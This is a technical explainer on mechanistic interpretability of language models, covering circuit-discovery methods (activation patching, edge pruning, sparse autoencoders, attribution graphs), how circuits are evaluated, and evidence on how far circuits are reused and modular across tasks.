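# Modular circuits in language models and the vulnerabilities that arise when features interact

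## Features, circuits and the tools used to find them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and it writes by choosing one, adding it to the passage and repeating the process. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights, often billions of them, until the predictions are good. Nobody specifies the procedures that the trained weights carry out. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to recover those procedures.

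Researchers describe a model's internal computation in terms of features and circuits. A feature represents a concept, such as the state of Texas or the grammatical number of a noun. A circuit is a set of connected parts that produces one behaviour, such as choosing between "is" and "are". Some circuits do the same job in several tasks, and a single answer usually draws on several circuits. These may reinforce each other or favour different outputs, and an input that changes their relative influence can change what the model writes.

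Features affect one another for two reasons that are easy to confuse. Learned interactions form during training because they improve the model's predictions. Interference arises only because the model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Telling the two apart requires tools that reveal cause and effect inside the network. These tools are still new, and what they miss limits what researchers can claim about circuits.

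### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers, a design that processes text as a sequence of tokens: words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and special characters. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every position. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update as

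$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the output of that layer's attention heads and $f_i^l$ is the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). At the end, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a matrix that yields a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and it converts the scores into probabilities.

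The running vector $h$ is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back, and that output stays there until a later layer cancels it. A component in an early layer can therefore directly affect a component many layers later.

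An MLP layer processes each token position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, passes each of the resulting numbers (the neurons) through a nonlinear function, multiplies the results by a second matrix, and adds the output to the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions. The heads in a layer run independently, and their outputs add together.

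Each head has two separable parts. The query-key part determines where the head gets its information. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position up to that point, and the better a key matches the query, the more weight that position receives. These weights form the attention pattern. The output-value part determines what the head copies from those positions and what it writes at the current one. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, the attention pattern is $A = \mathrm{softmax}(x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x)$, and the product $W_O W_V$ determines what information the head moves.

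A small circuit from the survey by Rai and colleagues shows how two attention heads can each do part of a task. Suppose a text has mentioned "Mr Dursley", which the model splits into "Mr", "D", "urs" and "ley", and "Mr D" now appears again. One head has already recorded, at the position of "urs", that the previous token was "D". A second head, called an induction head, uses its query-key part to match the new "D" to that record and its output-value part to copy "urs" forward. Together, the heads can continue any repeated sequence, whatever the words are.

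### Features, circuits, refusals and jailbreaks

Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look beyond single neurons for features. From here on, a feature is a direction in a model's activations (the values the network computes on a particular input) that represents one concept and is active on few inputs.

One proposed reason why a single neuron can respond to several unrelated features is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so some of the features' directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a readout along one feature's direction then also picks up any overlapping feature that is active on the same input.

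Researchers define circuits by treating the model as a graph, in which the nodes are components and the edges are the connections through which one component affects another. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that accounts for one behaviour. The nodes can be whole attention heads, single neurons or features. Unlike a circuit of heads, a circuit of features shows something about what the parts represent as well as which parts are involved.

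A refusal is a response in which a model declines a request, typically one that its developers trained it to treat as harmful. Some of the model's features represent the harm, and others make the model more likely to decline. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. It does not change the model's weights, so it can work only by changing which features become active, how strongly, and what they act on.

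### Activation patching

The basic experiment for finding a circuit is to swap one internal value and see whether the output changes. Rai and colleagues describe it as three runs. In the clean run, the model receives a prompt such as "The capital city of France is" and answers "Paris", and the researcher saves every component's activation. In the corrupted run, the prompt names Italy and the model answers "Rome". In the patched run, the model receives one of the two prompts again while the researcher overwrites one component's activation with its value from the other run.

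The direction of the swap affects what the result means. Putting a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Putting a clean value into a corrupted run tests whether the component is enough to restore at least some of the behaviour.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, express the size of the change as an indirect effect:

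$$\mathrm{IE}(m; a; x_{\text{clean}}, x_{\text{patch}}) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $a$ is the component's activation, $m$ is a number computed from the model's output, and "do" means the researcher sets the value directly. In their example, the clean input is "The teacher", the patch input is "The teachers", and $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". If replacing one neuron's activation with its value from the patch input raises $m$ sharply, that neuron carries information about grammatical number that the model uses to choose the verb.

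Ablation is the related practice of removing a component's contribution, and it is hard to choose what to put in its place. Zero is an arbitrary value that later layers may never have received in training. An average over many prompts is a milder change, but it can also be unnatural. For example, if a component's activations lie on a circle, their average lies at the centre, where no real activation falls. Resampling, which substitutes the component's value from another real prompt, avoids that problem for the single component, but the model might never produce that combination of old and new values by itself.

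The best-known circuit found this way is in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". They worked backwards from the output with path patching, a variant that changes a component's value only along chosen connections. The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this information to turn attention away from "John", and the rest, called name movers, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

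Removing all the name movers at once lowered the measured score by only 5%, because other heads that had not been doing this job took it over. A component can therefore matter in normal operation and still look dispensable when removed. Patching one component at a time will miss this kind of redundancy.

Cost is another difficulty, because each patch needs its own run. Attribution patching replaces the experiment with a linear estimate, the gradient of $m$ with respect to $a$ multiplied by the change in $a$:

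$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \nabla_a m\,\big|_{a=a_{\text{clean}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass are then enough to produce estimates for every component in the model. Marks and colleagues found these estimates accurate for most components but too low in the earliest layers. For those layers, they used a more computationally intensive method that averages gradients at ten points between the two values.

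### Learning a mask over connections

Scoring components one at a time also ignores how they combine. An alternative is to search for the whole circuit at once, by treating the choice of what to keep as something to optimise. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, leave the model's weights alone and attach an adjustable number $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1 to every connection from a component $j$ to a component $i$. What then passes along the connection is

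$$z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j$$

where $y_j$ is the normal output of $j$ and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on a corrupted prompt. At 1 the connection works as usual; at 0 it carries only the corrupted signal. An optimiser adjusts all these numbers together to keep the output close to that of the full model while a penalty drives most of them towards 0. At the end, a threshold turns each number into a plain yes or no.

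On a varied set of "Mary and John" sentences, this method found a circuit in GPT-2 small with 2.65 times fewer edges than the next best method's circuit, at equal faithfulness. It also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers compiled from known programs. The largest test was on CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges at this level of detail. About 1,500 of them (0.04%) were enough to match the full model's performance on a task about Boolean expressions.

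A mask of this kind shows which connections are sufficient, but not what they mean. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) went further. They trained models in which nearly all weights are zero, then learned a mask over individual neurons and channels. In one of these models, the circuit that closes a string of Python code with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and Gao and colleagues could describe every one. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention head uses the first to locate the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Replacing everything outside such circuits with averages preserves performance on the task, while removing the few nodes inside them ruins it. However, these models are very inefficient to train, and Gao and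 colleagues do not expect them ever to match the abilities of the leading models.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit, and later work still uses versions of them. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ the average task score when researchers replace everything outside a given set with averages.

Faithfulness asks whether the circuit alone performs like the full model, so that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. For the 26 heads, the gap was 0.46 against a full score of 3.56, which means that the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance. Marks and colleagues put the same idea on a common scale,

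$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

with $\emptyset$ for the model with everything averaged out. A value of 1 means that the circuit accounts for the whole behaviour.

Completeness asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. Imagine a model with two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. One of them alone would be perfectly faithful and would still be half the story. The test is to remove the same parts $K$ from the circuit and from the model and check that the two still agree:

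$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \ \text{should be small for every } K \subseteq C$$

In the example, removing the known circuit leaves the explanation with nothing while the model carries on with its twin.

Minimality requires every part of the circuit to be necessary. For each node $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other nodes such that, once $K$ is removed, also removing $v$ clearly changes the score. Without this condition, the entire model would count as a good circuit for everything it does.

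The 26-head circuit did well on minimality but had mixed results on completeness. Random choices of $K$ revealed no serious disagreement between the circuit and the model, but a search for the worst case found sets where they differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the full score. Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit without the backup heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the fuller circuit's, even though it was easier to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete. A good faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found the whole mechanism.

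More recent work has found problems with faithfulness itself. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that an average over many prompts can hide failures on particular ones. Agreement on a single prompt is even weaker evidence. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), a circuit may compute a very different function from the model and just happen to match it on that prompt. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes circuit non-uniqueness, in which two distinct circuits both preserve a model's performance on the same task, so a faithful circuit may not be the only one.

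Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the faithfulness score ranks circuits correctly. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size and checked which one matched the model's own answers more often on new prompts. Across four automated discovery methods, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. The error rate depended heavily on the kind of ablation. On a task about comparing years, using circuits that Geng and colleagues had altered by hand, it was 4.4% when ablated activations were replaced with resampled values and 53.4% when they were replaced with zeros.

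Geng and colleagues argue that replacing the signals outside a circuit changes the conditions under which the parts inside it run, so the faithfulness score partly reflects how well the circuit works with artificial inputs. In 96 of 100 cases where the score had ranked the worse circuit higher, restoring some of the original signals reversed the ranking, though they had selected those cases. Their own measure of which circuit is better also relies on resampled values. It counts matching answers, whereas the faithfulness score compares whole probability distributions, and this difference may explain some of the disagreement. Even so, relying on a single score seems unwise. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a toolkit that evaluates circuits in six ways, including whether the search finds the same circuit again on resampled data.

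### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Patching and masking need units to work on, and whole heads or neurons are seldom interpretable. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train alongside a finished model to break its activations into features. In the version that Marks and colleagues used, it rewrites an activation vector $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

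The $v_i$ are the feature directions, and there are many times more of them than $x$ has dimensions. Each $f_i(x)$ measures how active feature $i$ is, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error, the part of $x$ that the features don't capture. Training favors a small error and few active features.

For subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, fewer than 100 nodes built from features explained most of the behaviour, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Human raters also found the features easier to interpret than neurons. But those nodes include error terms, and removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The 86-node circuit that Marks and colleagues interpreted in detail had a faithfulness of 0.21.

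Some features may also belong to the tool rather than the model. The researcher chooses the number of directions, so a dictionary with 30 million entries does not show that a model has 30 million concepts. Shi and colleagues review experiments on artificial data with known features, in which two common designs reproduced about 71% of the variation but found only 7% to 9% of the true directions. They also report that dictionaries whose directions barely moved from their random starting values score close to trained ones on several standard evaluations. These near-random dictionaries are worse at controlling a model's behaviour on a task through edits to a few features, which is a reason to give interventions more weight than sensible-sounding labels.

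An autoencoder describes what is present at one place in the model. To trace a computation, one must also get through the MLP layers, where the nonlinear function makes the influence of one feature on another depend on everything else in the input. A transcoder deals with this by imitating the MLP layer itself: it takes the layer's input and predicts its output by way of sparse features. The direct contribution of a transcoder feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ then splits into two factors,

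$$z_i \cdot \langle d_i, u_j \rangle$$

where $z_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ on the current input, $d_i$ is the direction it writes and $u_j$ is the direction that feature $j$ reads. The second factor depends on the transcoder's weights alone and is the same for every input. As Shi and colleagues stress, it is a property of the transcoder, and it tells us about the original model only as far as the imitation is accurate.

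### Attribution graphs

The most developed work with transcoders is Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which uses a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting these features for the MLP layers gives a replacement model that runs by itself. For an 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, and the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original about half the time, on prompts picked to exclude easy predictions. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model, had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

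Matching half the time is not enough to explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original model's run. At every layer and token position, they also add an error term equal to the difference between the original output and the transcoder's reconstruction. The local model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly, but only for that prompt, because the error terms come from that run. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes the same limit in its own version of the technique.

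With all this fixed, the influence of one feature on the next is linear, and an attribution graph can lay it out. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

the activity of the source multiplied by the strength of all the linear paths between them. The total input to a feature is the sum of the edges that arrive at it. A full graph can have millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes it to the nodes with the most influence on the output. The default setting removes around nine nodes in ten and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained. A researcher then sorts the surviving features by hand into groups with related meanings.

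In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their published case studies come from that quarter, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. The figure is an informal estimate for one model that is now two years old, and it is little evidence of how well the method would work on much larger models.

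One cause of these failures is error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation, so any path that leads back to one stops there. Better transcoders have reduced the problem but not removed it. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), the best design reached a replacement score of 0.617, so roughly 38% of the influence on the output still started in error nodes. (It scored 0.902 on completeness, a more lenient measure of the share of inputs to important nodes that the graph accounts for. This measure is unrelated to the completeness test by Wang and colleagues.) Unusual text makes the problem worse. Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a request, written in scrambled letters, for malicious software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they could not find out what had triggered the refusal. Anyone who studies jailbreaks will run into this problem, since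 many jailbreaks rely on odd-looking text.

Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but misses the key induction step, in which the model matches the second "Aunt" to the first. On a multiple-choice question, the graph likewise shows the model copying the letter of the correct option but not how it recognised that option as correct. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* added a method that explains attention through interactions between features.

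A graph also omits features that were inactive on the prompt, even when the output depended on another feature suppressing them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar people suppress features for being unable to answer a question. To see this, the researchers had to compare a prompt about a famous name with one about an invented name and examine the features that were active in at least one of the two. This works when researchers already suspect which comparison to make.

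### Same output, different mechanism

The local replacement model's error terms guarantee that it matches the original model exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way. Similarly, a program that adds numbers digit by digit agrees with a table of memorised sums on every sum in the table. Changing a carried digit partway through the calculation changes the program's answer, but the same change can't be made to the table because it doesn't carry digits.

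A transcoder could differ from a model in much the same way. It is trained to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers on ordinary text, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a transcoder that did this perfectly could be computing a different function, whose outputs would diverge from the model's on unfamiliar inputs. They also describe a likely example, a prompt about capital cities on which transcoders fitted to single layers showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer version replaces this repetition with a few early features. The graph is then far easier to read, but if the features really do reinforce each other across the model's layers, the graph omits it.

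Attribution graphs are hypotheses that can be tested by steering the original model. The researcher picks a group of features, raises or lowers their activity during a run, feeds the altered values into the model's MLP outputs over a range of layers, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. If the graph is right, the downstream features and the answer should change as it predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues did this for an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a separate group of features for naming a capital. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the capital-naming features largely unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken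 from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". That result is hard to explain without an intermediate step that represents the state.

Some steering results are less informative. The technique fixes activations within the range of layers being changed, so some of the predicted effects there are bound to appear. Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as the strongest evidence. Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention patterns fixed while steering, so their checks, like their graphs, miss effects that come from changes in those patterns.

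They did test the method more broadly. Across many pairs of features, the influence assigned by a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, the effects pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), then diverged as discrepancies accumulated across layers. Their sizes diverged much more than their directions. In the case studies, they usually altered whole groups of features and reported the range of layers with the largest effect, so a successful check is better evidence of an influence's direction than of its strength.

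## What makes a circuit modular, and how modular language models are

A faithful circuit shows that certain parts of a model are enough to produce a behaviour on one task, but it doesn't show whether those parts form a module. Researchers who call language models modular can mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

A function, such as copying a name from earlier in a text, is localised if a small part of the model performs it. It is reused if that part does the same job in several tasks. It is combinable if joining that part to others produces behaviour predictable from what each part does. It is removable if taking that part out stops the function but leaves the model's other abilities intact. A module is a circuit, or part of one, that is both reused and combinable.

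To show that a function is localised, researchers need a small circuit that reproduces the behaviour by itself and whose removal breaks it. Reuse is harder to show, because an attention head can appear in two circuits and do a different job in each. To count as reused, the head must receive the same kind of information in both tasks and affect later parts of the model in the same way. The best evidence that circuits combine is a prediction made before the experiment. To test removal, researchers ablate the circuit and check the model on other tasks as well. They compare the results with a control that ablates equally many random parts, because any large ablation does some damage.

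Reusing parts across tasks makes individual abilities harder to remove. If ten tasks depend on one part, removing it harms all ten. A model could therefore be easy to explain, because a few parts account for most of its behavior, even though deleting one ability would harm many others.

### Measuring overlap

Most studies of reuse begin by counting the nodes that two circuits share. For circuits $C_1$ and $C_2$, the two common measures are intersection over union and intersection over minimum:

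$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|} \qquad \mathrm{IoM} = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{\min(|C_1|, |C_2|)}$$

IoU, also known as the Jaccard index, is the number of nodes two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. IoM is the fraction of the smaller circuit's nodes that also appear in the larger one. A circuit of 10 nodes that sits entirely within a circuit of 40 has an IoU of 0.25 and an IoM of 1.

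Both scores depend on circuit size. If two circuits each contain a random fraction $p$ of the model's nodes, their expected IoU is about $p/(2-p)$ and their expected IoM is about $p$. Two random circuits that each take up 40% of a model would have an expected IoU of about 0.25, compared with about 0.0005 if each took up 0.1%.

The choice of search method can matter even more. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran two standard attribution methods on five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average IoU of only 0.23, while one method's circuits for different tasks averaged 0.56. Wording matters too, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found average IoUs between 0.30 and 0.66, measured over connections, for circuits from variants of the same task.

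Node overlap is also weak evidence of what a circuit can do. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) therefore separates structural overlap from functional overlap. It measures functional overlap by running the model on task A with only task B's circuit intact and corrupted values everywhere else. It then divides the resulting faithfulness score, $F(A,B)$, by $F(A,A)$, the score of A's own circuit. Task B's circuit could score well while sharing few connections with A's circuit if its parts serve more than one purpose.

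### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The circuit takes three steps to find the name that occurs only once.

The first step happens at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and output its position. Induction heads produce the same information by matching the second "John" to a record of the first, which an earlier head stored at the word after it.

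Next, at the last word, "to", the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and pass on what the earlier heads wrote there. Their output enters the queries of the name mover heads and steers those heads away from "John". It carries two signals, the position of the first "John" and the name itself, and the position matters more. When Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads, the model's preference for "Mary" fell. Altering the position signal in the output of the duplicate token and induction heads caused at least 88% of that drop, while changing the name but keeping its position caused less than 8%.

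In the last step, the name movers attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. On average, 59% of their attention goes to "Mary". Wang and colleagues tested whether these heads copy names in general by simulating each one attending perfectly to a name and looking at which tokens its output favoured. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

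The circuit also has two heads that lower the score of whatever name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident. Another eight heads are backups that take over when the name movers are removed, so name copying is hard to remove even though it is localised.

Even the localisation is incomplete, because Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers running. Removing any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together destroyed the ability. The 26 heads therefore account for how information moves between words, while an unknown amount of the computation happens elsewhere.

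Since the circuit relies on repetition to distinguish the two names, repeating both should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again ("Mary had a good day"), and the model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. They come from a learned interaction in which the model suppresses repeated names. This helps in most sentences of this kind, but adding an ordinary sentence can make it work against the right answer. The full mechanism is less clear, because the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which never happens in the sentences that Wang and colleagues used to find the circuit.

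### The same heads in a second task

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) asked whether the model uses these heads for anything else. They studied GPT-2 Medium, a larger model in the same family, and first confirmed that it also has the name circuit.

In the second task, Colored Objects, the prompt lists three things, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of one of them. The prompt shares almost no wording with the sentences about Mary and John, but in both tasks the model has to detect that a word is repeated and use this to choose one item to copy.

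The two circuits are very similar. In Colored Objects, duplicate token and induction heads detect that "pencil" has appeared twice, and mover heads, mostly the same ones as in the name task, copy a colour to the output. The circuits differ mainly in the middle, where the name circuit steers the mover heads' attention away from the wrong tokens, while the colour circuit uses three "content gatherer" heads to steer it towards the right ones. When Merullo and colleagues blocked these three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as choosing among the three colours at random.

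Of the 32 most important heads, 25 (78%) belonged to both circuits. The other seven match the differences that Merullo and colleagues describe: three inhibition heads and a negative mover in one circuit, and three content gatherers in the other. That makes the 78% an IoU, and the IoM would be 25 out of 28, or 89%. Circuits do not always overlap this much. In GPT-2 small, a circuit that other researchers had found for comparing years shared essentially no heads with the name circuit.

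A repair experiment gives better evidence of reuse than the head count. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. It was 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only the negative mover.

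The jump in accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers had to know the right answer to decide where to point the heads, and the negative mover lowers the score of whatever it attends to. But changing the inhibition heads also affected the mover heads. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the answer roughly tripled. We would expect both effects from the name circuit, so they are good evidence that the inhibition and mover heads interact in the same way in the two tasks. However, this evidence comes from only two tasks, both about picking from a short list, in a model from 2019. This study, too, left the MLP layers out of the circuit.

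### Ten string operations and their unions

Reuse of whole circuits is easier to study when the tasks have a known relationship. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a model on ten operations that edit strings of symbols. Six take one string: copy, echo (write the last symbol again), repeat (write the whole string twice), reverse, swap (exchange the first and last symbols) and shift (move the first symbol to the end). The other four take two strings and either join them, in one order or the other, or drop one.

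The model is an encoder-decoder with about 58 million parameters, in which one stack of layers processes the input and another generates the output. Its accuracy ranged from 94% to 100% on the single-string operations and from 83% to nearly 100% on the others.

For each operation, Mondorf and colleagues learned a mask like that of Bhaskar and colleagues, but over individual activations instead of connections. They replaced each activation outside the mask with its average on that operation. Each activation has a number $s_i$, and its mask value is $\sigma(\beta s_i)$, where $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Raising $\beta$ during training makes this rise steeper until every mask value is effectively 0 or 1.

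They tested the method on four small transformers whose correct circuits they knew, because they had written the programs and compiled them into weights. It recovered every neuron. The compiled echo program was right only 42% of the time, and the recovered circuit had the same accuracy. Runs on the trained model gave the same circuit whatever the random seed.

The circuits for single-string operations all had a faithfulness above 0.94 on their own tasks, where 1 means that the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's. The two-string circuits scored between 0.90 and 0.99. The circuits ranged in size from roughly 13% of the activations for copy to 39% for prepend, which writes the second string before the first.

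The circuits for echo, repeat and swap could also copy, and they contain most of the copy circuit, but the copy circuit could do almost nothing else. The copy circuit's faithfulness on swap was 0.64 over the whole output but 0.01 on the symbols where copying and swapping give different results, so the higher score came from the symbols that both operations leave unchanged.

Overlap in nodes did not predict how well circuits performed one another's tasks. Most pairs of circuits had an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30. Reverse, swap and shift overlapped more, with IoUs of 0.36 to 0.42 and an IoM of about 0.60, but they did worse on one another's tasks than several pairs that overlapped less.

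Mondorf and colleagues then merged circuits, keeping every activation that belonged to either one. Some of the unions could do things that neither circuit could do alone, but others lost abilities:

| Circuits merged | Tested on | First alone | Second alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat + reverse | echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| swap + reverse | shift | 7% | 0% | 33% |
| swap + repeat | reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
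| swap + reverse | reverse | 27% | 96% | 45% |
| swap + repeat | repeat | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| reverse + echo | echo | 0% | 93% | 6% |

Mondorf and colleagues read the gains as a sign of some modularity, but the evidence that circuits combine looks weaker. Writing a string twice and writing it backwards do not obviously add up to repeating its last symbol, which is the echo task. The full model can already echo, so the union of the two circuits may restore just enough of the model for that ability to return. Adding the swap circuit to the repeat circuit also wipes out the ability to repeat, which would not happen if circuits combined cleanly.

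The averages used for ablation may explain part of this. An average over swap examples contains whatever those examples share, including the fact that the task is swap. In a union of two circuits, the activations outside both are replaced with averages from the first circuit's task, so they may push the model towards that task regardless of the input. Wang and colleagues avoided a similar problem by averaging over sentences with three unrelated names. The cross-task patterns for single-string operations disappeared when zeros replaced the averages, though zeros cause distortions of their own.

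This model is also very different from a chat model. It has a tiny fraction of the parameters, and it was trained on about 83,000 examples of a synthetic language designed so that operations build on one another. Each input names the operation to perform. A chat model is trained on general text and then on how to respond to people, and it must infer from the wording of a request which abilities to use. The string experiments show that circuits can overlap in function when their tasks overlap, but they don't show that a chat model contains a set of interchangeable parts.

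### What heads do outside the test

All the circuits so far come from narrow sets of prompts. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe an Anthropic tool for looking at an attention head across ordinary data. They used it on heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had linked to particular tasks, and concluded that what a head does across all data rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

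One head, which attends from one line break to the previous one, was known for helping the model track the length of a line of text. On ordinary text, it also links the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and the pieces of long words. The activations for these three jobs fall into separate clusters, and most of the examples Luger and colleagues examined fit one of the three. Even so, they had not fully described any of the jobs. When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 and then stopped, which the earlier analysis had not explained.

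A different head appears to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant and copy it, whether this is the correct option in a multiple-choice question, the label for a sentiment or the name of the next speaker in a dialogue. It had seemed to pick the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activate it most are such questions. Luger and colleagues think finding and copying relevant content is a single general job, but they are not sure, partly because they could not describe it precisely enough to test.

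If the line-width head appeared in circuits for both line breaks and dates, those circuits would share a node that performs a different function in each. The answer-selection head, by contrast, is closer to a real module. A researcher who studied only multiple-choice questions would have given it too narrow a name.

A head can have several unrelated functions without superposition, because its output has many dimensions and it can write each function's result in a direction that later layers can tell apart. A neuron writes in only one direction and depends on other neurons to make its meaning clear. Luger and colleagues do not know whether the line-width head's functions are in superposition, but removing the whole head would disable all three either way.

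### Removing one task's circuit

Li and Subramani found circuits for six tasks, including addition, the name task and science questions, and measured how much performance on each task fell when they removed its own circuit or another task's. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP layers as the nodes and once with single MLP neurons.

When circuits were made up of attention heads and whole layers, removing a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy only slightly more than removing another task's circuit. The difference was 0.7 percentage points under one attribution method and 5.4 under the other. The circuits for different tasks contain largely the same MLP layers, and in Llama-3.2-3B the few heads that all the tasks share have general-purpose roles.

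The results for single neurons were nearly the reverse. Removing a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than removing another task's neurons, but the model used different neurons for different examples of the same task. The neurons that appeared in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and layers. A circuit made of the neurons that addition examples share therefore leaves out most of the neurons the model uses on any particular sum. Li and Subramani also report preliminary evidence that circuits built from features do not solve this problem.

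Larger models show a clearer division at the level of neurons. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they took the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores. Tasks in the same area shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different areas. Disabling one task's neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same area and by 2.5% on tasks in other areas.

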